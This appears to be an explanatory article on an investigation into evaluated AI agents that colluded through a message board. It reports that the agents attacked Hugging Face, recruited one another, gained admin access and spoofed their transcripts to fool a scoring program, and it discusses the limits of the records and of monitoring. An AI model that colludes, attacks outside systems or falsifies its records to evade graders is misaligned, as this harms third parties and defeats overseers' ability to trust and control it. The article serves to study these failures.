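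The fact that 700 agents attacked Hugging Face doesn't show that they coordinated. They had similar tasks and nearly all ran on the same model, so each might have decided independently that Hugging Face held useful information. One way to check is to measure how often agents with the same tasks attacked Hugging Face without finding the message board. The investigators had no proper comparison group for this because OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for traces of that board.

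The order of events makes it unlikely that the agents joined the attack independently. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board. Early the next morning it found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and another agent repeated the method and posted the result. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Transcripts from this period show agents reading about the discovery and deciding to drop other projects.

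Some agents also acted against their own interests by running experiments that could ruin their attempts at the test but would give other agents information about the scoring. This resembles the "plus factors" that US courts look for in antitrust cases, but here the agents' requests and replies also show how they recruited one another.

Even a complete message log would have left doubts about who wrote what, because the board did not verify identities. One agent accidentally posted under another's name, and an agent warned in its reasoning that "names can be posted by anyone". At least 19 agents later published keys that others could use to check their signatures, but only 429 messages were signed.

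The transcripts largely resolved this problem. The investigators randomly sampled 100 messages and looked for the action that had produced each one. From this they concluded that agents in their dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also found that a name usually referred to the same agent throughout.

Transcripts could also show whether an agent had copied an idea or come up with it independently. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, and nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created one because the main list of messages had become too long. Its reasoning suggests that it thought of the idea independently. The following day, a third agent looked at an existing mailbox and wrote that it would adopt the convention. An observer who saw only the dates on the mailboxes might have assumed that the idea had spread from the first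 one.

Agents that coordinate can also act at the same time for an unrelated reason. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the main organisers of the attack. This would probably stand out in a timing test. Because so many stopped together and the agents had not discussed a shared deadline, Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended the runs.

### How reliable were the records?

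Some agents falsified parts of their transcripts. They expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the hidden code, so they developed ways to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. The investigators found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All of these were small tests that were easy to recognise. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". More careful falsification would be harder to find, so the failure to find any is only weak evidence that none occurred.

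The records were also incomplete. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and some agents had communicated elsewhere. OpenAI copied the message log on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to systems that held the board, so they could have changed the log before it was copied. Wijk and colleagues consider significant changes unlikely, because they never saw an agent succeed in deleting a message and the agents had little reason to do so.

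Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process), so the investigators used AI agents to search and summarise them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the attack. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the attacking agent had disguised it as harmless. The investigators saw no direct evidence that the analysis agents lied, but could not rule it out.

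These errors affect some findings more than others. The existence of tens of thousands of messages does not depend on an AI's judgement, and the investigators traced important exchanges to particular agents. Estimates of the agents' motives are less certain. One search found that at least 20% of the agents showed an interest in tampering with transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria put the figure at about 50%.

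OpenAI also set the dates for the investigation, agreed its seven questions with the investigators and could remove confidential information from the published account. The agreed scope excluded whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern and how training had produced it. The investigators said that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. On LessWrong, one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected to calling it independent under these conditions, and another thought its scope much too narrow. Their criticism matters most for conclusions about the cause of the incident and OpenAI's handling of it, since the agents' own messages support the finding of coordination.

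### Alerts before the attack

OpenAI had earlier signs of a problem. A transcript from 26 June records an agent discovering a message board on which agents with different tasks were helping each other. According to the timeline at collusion.wiki, a security alert the next day flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to evaluations and decided they did not need to stop the run, but the traffic could have come from many agents working either separately or together.

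On 4 July, agents' heavy use of an internal software store caused an outage. OpenAI opened a security investigation, paused some evaluations and replaced the store two days later. The replacement erased the messages that agents had left there, removing evidence that investigators could have used to determine whether the agents were coordinating. OpenAI restarted the experiments on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again by the following afternoon.

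Readers on LessWrong disagreed about whether a better monitor would catch the next incident. One thought that anyone who understood the task would have recognised the misconduct from almost any single transcript. Another agreed that most of the transcripts contained obvious evidence, but worried that future agents might divide incriminating steps among themselves, so no single transcript would reveal the plan.

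### What carried the conclusion in each case

Output statistics were the main evidence only for the four Moltbook accounts, where they supported common control. On DseWiki and in the Hugging Face attack, readable messages were the main evidence that agents influenced one another. Network addresses and OpenAI's admission identified the operator of the wiki agents. In the Hugging Face case, private transcripts established facts that the messages alone could not, including who had written each message, who had acted on it and which ideas agents had copied.

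The number of posts or requests helped investigators decide where to look. DseWiki's sudden revival was obvious from its edit history, and the outage at OpenAI prompted a security investigation. But investigators could interpret the activity only because the agents had written to each other in fairly plain English and copies of many messages survived. If the wiki agents had used a private code, or the moderator's deletions had been permanent, outsiders might have had little more than a burst of edits from one cloud provider.
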